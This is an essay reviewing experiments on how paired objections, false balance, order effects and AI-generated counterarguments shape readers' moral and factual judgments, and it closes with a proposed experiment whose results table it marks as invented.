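People randomly assigned two favourable reports ended up about one point more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that capital punishment reduces crime than people assigned two unfavourable ones. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents. Reports that people disliked and dismissed as unconvincing therefore still influenced them.

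Support for capital punishment itself changed less, by an estimated 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. A paired objection to a factual premise might likewise change readers' beliefs about the premise but have little effect on their moral verdict.

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) tested whether objections backfire when people care more about the issue. They asked people for their most deeply held political positions and had GPT-3 write arguments against them. In experiments with calm arguments, people held their positions as strongly as before or slightly less strongly. Their views hardened only when the arguments were hostile and abusive. A politely worded objection is therefore unlikely to make most readers more extreme.

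These results don't show that people respond more to good evidence than to bad. Guess and Coppock used invented reports, and people moved towards whichever conclusion they had read. A reader who moves equally far towards sound and unsound arguments has a discrimination of zero, even though they aren't stubborn.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can evaluate mixed evidence without bias and still end up disagreeing more. Suppose the strongest objection to a moral theory is that it has a conclusion most people find repugnant. A reader who thinks moral intuitions are reliable should lose confidence in the theory, but one who thinks they are worthless might gain confidence, because a long search for objections has found nothing stronger. Researchers would have to know how reliable moral intuitions are before they could say which reader is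 reasoning badly.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried to reduce biased assimilation. They thought people err because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment participants evaluated evidence on social issues, and in the other participants tested their impressions of someone's personality.

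Some participants received an instruction to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible did. One plausible reason is that biased people usually think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

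A paired objection resembles the second method, because readers see the other side without having to think of it. A chatbot could also use the first method. After giving an argument for a conclusion the reader likes, it could ask, "Would you accept the same reasoning if it led to the opposite conclusion?" The chatbot doesn't need to find a good objection to ask this, so the question might help when it has overlooked a flaw in the argument.

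Experts can also benefit from thinking of reasons themselves. In a study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, experts showed less anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on estimates, after they had listed arguments against the number. They came up with these arguments themselves, so giving readers a paired objection may have a smaller effect.

In the capital-punishment experiments, however, less bias doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgment. Bias is the gap between how supporters and opponents rate the same study. That gap shrinks if both groups judge the study's quality better, but also if both become unsure and give every study a middling rating.

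### Order effects in professional philosophers

Philosophical training might protect people from some of these problems. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They showed professional philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of moral cases in different orders. Two of the cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path.

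The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements roughly as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. By then, they had all seen the same cases, so the order gave them no reason to prefer one principle to another. In a 2015 follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects persisted among philosophers who considered themselves experts on the issue and among those encouraged to reflect before answering.

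Order effects are a rare kind of evidence in philosophy because they reveal a fault in people's judgments without anyone having to know the right answer. If two otherwise similar groups endorse different principles only because they saw the cases in a different order, at least some people's answers don't depend on the merits alone.

This result is a reason for caution about relying on experts to judge paired objections. A designer might ask philosophers to rate whether an objection defeats an argument, or train a model on their ratings. Those ratings could depend on whether the philosophers read the argument or the objection first, or on which other arguments they had just read. Randomising the order and averaging over several raters would remove much of this effect from the data, but a reader of a chatbot's answer normally sees only one order, with the argument first.

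### False balance

Journalists sometimes give equal space to two sides of a question on which nearly all experts agree. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested how this affects readers. He told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side.

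Reading the balanced comments made participants think the experts agreed less. It also made their ratings distinguish less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. This happened even though participants had the exact numbers in front of them and could in principle have ignored the two comments.

Pairing an argument with an objection gives each side one argument, which can make a strong argument look weaker than it is. For example, a system might argue that torturing someone for fun is wrong because it causes terrible suffering for no good reason. The objection might be that some societies have enjoyed watching torture. This shows that people have approved of torture, not that they were right to, but a reader who counts the arguments instead of weighing them might conclude that the question is open.

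A weak objection can also mislead readers in the other direction, since the persuasion experiments suggest that an unsound argument may seem stronger after the objection fails to refute it. Either way, the danger is greatest when readers can't tell that the objection is weak.

One remedy is to label the objection, for instance by saying that few philosophers accept it. Koehler's result suggests that such a label may not fully correct the impression of balance, so it would be safer to let the system report that it found no good objection. The share of philosophers who accept an objection is also weaker evidence than a scientific consensus, because philosophers can't test their views against results as scientists can.

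Readers may also want to know who wrote an objection. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel argues that a view is more likely to be worth thinking about if an expert human wrote it, and that the same words from a language model would be weaker evidence of this. Such evidence is useful because readers have limited time and can't fully check every argument, though it doesn't affect whether an argument is sound.

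A designer could supply this kind of evidence by asking experts to approve the model's objections. In the comments, another philosopher, Dale Miller, similarly argues that it matters less whether a human wrote a paper if a leading journal has published it. But Schwitzgebel also warns that passively agreeing with a text takes much less thought than writing one. An expert who approves hundreds of model-written objections might let through some that they would never have raised themselves.

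### Reversed judgements about moral dilemmas

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed people AI-generated objections just after they had made a moral judgement. The 130 participants were 56 younger adults, aged 19 to 28, and 74 older adults, aged 65 to 83. They read the switch and footbridge dilemmas and rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five, on a 6-point scale. They also rated their confidence and how difficult they had found the decision.

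The researchers had already used GPT-4o to write a case for each answer to each dilemma. Each participant watched a video of ChatGPT producing the case against their answer, read it aloud and then judged the dilemma again. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that they had prepared a counterargument to each answer, so the video was not the AI's assessment of their answer.

In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in the footbridge dilemma 37% did. Older adults reversed their judgements more often than younger adults (39% compared with 23% in the switch dilemma, and 41% compared with 32% in the footbridge), but the overall difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The younger adults were also more likely to have used a language model before (84% compared with 12%).

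People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgement. So were people with low confidence, though only in the switch dilemma. General trust in AI made no significant difference, which somewhat supports the idea that people respond to the argument and not just to its source.

Some of these people would probably have changed their answers without a counterargument. Moving from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") counted as a reversal, and there was no control group that answered the question twice without a counterargument. An experimenter also reminded people of their first answer just before presenting the case against it, which may have suggested that they should reconsider. The study therefore can't show how many of the reversals the counterarguments caused.

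Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why people reversed their judgements, because the questions had no correct answer. People might have learned something, let the AI do the thinking, wanted to conform or been unduly persuaded by the AI.

Before the counterargument, 84 participants thought it appropriate to pull the switch and 46 thought it inappropriate. Suppose, for illustration, that 32% of each group reversed. About 27 people would leave the first group and 15 would join it, leaving 72 who thought it appropriate. Accuracy would fall from 65% to 55% if pulling the switch is right, but rise from 35% to 45% if it is wrong. Whether the experiment counts as evidence of harm or of benefit would therefore depend on a question that philosophers still argue about.

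Measuring the quality of people's reasons instead of their answers would help only partly, because someone might repeat the AI's argument perfectly without having checked it. Tamura and colleagues discuss a proposal by Landes and colleagues that people check an AI system's moral advice for serious errors and, if they find none, accept it when it seems good enough. A reader who does this could summarize an unsound argument very well and still miss a flaw that is hard to see.

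The same limit applies to any experiment that reports only how many people changed their minds. Comparing responses to good and bad objections would avoid this limit, but someone would have to know which objections are good.

Tamura and colleagues also tested objections to people's own answers. When an AI instead pairs its own argument with an objection, readers may have less reason to defend the argument and may find it harder to tell what the AI recommends.

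### Whether results on factual questions carry over

Most of the evidence for paired objections and similar designs comes from questions with known answers. People disagree about how well it applies to philosophy.

The case for transfer is that there may be no better way to learn. If a way of handling arguments helps people with physics, history and logic, where they can check the results, it is reasonable to try it on moral and philosophical questions, where they can't. People seem to have developed their reasoning on practical problems with visible consequences, and they use many of the same abilities in philosophy. On this view, someone who learns to spot an ambiguous word in an argument about medicine should be able to spot one in an argument about free will.

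Practice on factual questions may not prepare people to judge philosophical arguments, because some ways of misleading people may occur only in philosophy. For instance, an argument might depend on an intuition that seems obvious only because of how the author described the example, and factual questions would not teach readers to notice this. Training people or models on philosophical examples instead is difficult because researchers often disagree about which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Philosophy may also require a kind of thinking that factual questions don't exercise.

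Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear reasoning in general, combined with logic and rules of thumb that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simpler theories. This makes some transfer likely. But he also thinks ethics may be unusually hard to evaluate, and that some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer. He therefore wants AI systems to do philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection.

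Under this standard, researchers could test whether readers still stood by their verdicts after hearing the whole exchange and thinking about it for a month, rather than whether an objection moved them towards the truth. But successful manipulation can also produce a view that people endorse on reflection. A critic commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that human evaluation may not be safe when a far more capable system is trying to satisfy it, and that people disagree so much about philosophy that much of what they now believe must be wrong.

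Whether results from factual experiments transfer to moral and philosophical arguments probably depends on the type of flaw. Some flaws are visible in the text, as when an argument contradicts itself, a word changes its meaning or an objection misquotes a premise. Finding these takes much the same skill on any subject. Other flaws lie in a general principle, such as the claim that disagreement rules out knowledge. Factual experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether readers can judge objections involving such principles, because readers in those experiments could usually rely on a fact.

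### A direct test

An experiment could find out whether paired objections help with philosophical arguments by planting the flaws. Researchers would write pairs of arguments that look alike and have the same conclusion, and add a mistake to one of each pair. For example:

1. It is wrong to break a promise without a good reason.
2. Anna broke her promise to Ben without a good reason.
3. So what Anna did was wrong.

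In the flawed version, premise 2 becomes "Anna broke her promise to Ben, and Ben can't think of a good reason for it." The conclusion no longer follows, because Anna may have had a reason that Ben doesn't know about. It may still be true, so participants can't find the flaw just by deciding whether they agree with the conclusion.

Nobody can prove that the first version is sound, because a philosopher could dispute premise 1. The researchers could come close by telling participants to take the facts about Anna as given and by using only principles that philosophers with very different theories accept.

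Each argument would appear in one of four ways:

- **Alone.** The reader sees no objection.
- **With an unanswered objection.** For the flawed version, this might be that Ben doesn't know all of Anna's reasons. For the sound version, it might be that a promise made under threat isn't binding.
- **With an answered objection.** The author of the flawed version might reply that Anna would have told Ben if she had a good reason. The author of the sound version might reply that a threat would itself be a good reason to break the promise.
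- **With an irrelevant objection.** This might be that many people keep promises only because they fear being caught.

The irrelevant objection should be as long and as confidently worded as the others. It measures how much people's verdicts change merely from reading some criticism and spending more time on the argument.

Participants would accept the argument, reject it or say that they couldn't tell, and then explain any mistake they had found. The explanation matters because someone could reject the flawed version for a bad reason. Nobody should see both versions of an argument, since comparing them would reveal the flaw. Half the arguments should be flawed, and their order should vary from person to person.

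The researchers would also have to decide who writes the objections. They could have a person who knows the flaw write them, to measure how much an ideal objection can help, or have a model find the flaw itself, to measure how well the safeguard would work in practice. Running both versions would show whether the main obstacle is the model's ability to find good objections or the reader's ability to use them.

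The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Display | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Irrelevant objection | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Unanswered objection | 68% | 34% | 34 points |
| Answered objection | 78% | 52% | 26 points |

Here the irrelevant objection lowers acceptance of both sound and flawed arguments by 10 points, an effect of general doubt alone. The relevant, unanswered objection lowers acceptance of sound arguments by a further 2 points and of flawed ones by a further 16, so its content improves discrimination between them by 14 points. Replies raise acceptance of both kinds of argument, especially flawed ones, which removes more than half of that improvement.

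A developer would still have to consider how often the AI's arguments are sound. The unanswered objection makes people 26 points more accurate on flawed arguments and 12 points less accurate on sound ones, compared with no objection. By the formula introduced earlier, it raises overall accuracy only if fewer than 68% (26/38) of the arguments are sound.

The experiment would need roughly 360 judgements for each version of the arguments in each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point difference in discrimination between the relevant and irrelevant objections. That is about 2,900 judgements in all, or 360 people judging eight arguments each. The true number would be higher because judgements by the same person or about the same argument tend to be similar. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many judgements.

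Researchers have tried parts of this design. Trouche and colleagues measured how well people distinguished arguments for valid answers from arguments for invalid ones, but did not show participants objections. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned combinations of evidence but did not vary the quality of the evidence. Tamura and colleagues tested AI objections on a moral question, but did not include deliberately flawed objections or an irrelevant one for comparison.

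The same experiment could also help settle the dispute about transfer if it included harder arguments. Participants could first judge arguments with a flaw in the wording, such as the one about Anna, and then judge arguments that rest on a principle most philosophers think has been refuted by a counterexample. One such principle is that knowledge is simply justified true belief. Someone who checks a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but most philosophers would say they don't know it.

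If objections helped readers tell sound arguments from ones with flawed wording, but not from ones that rely on refuted principles, that would be evidence against the benefit transferring to arguments philosophers still dispute, such as the one about moral knowledge. If objections helped equally with both kinds of flaw, it would be more reasonable to expect some benefit for disputed arguments. Researchers could check disputed arguments only for faults that don't depend on which answer is right, such as whether readers' verdicts change when the objection comes before the argument.
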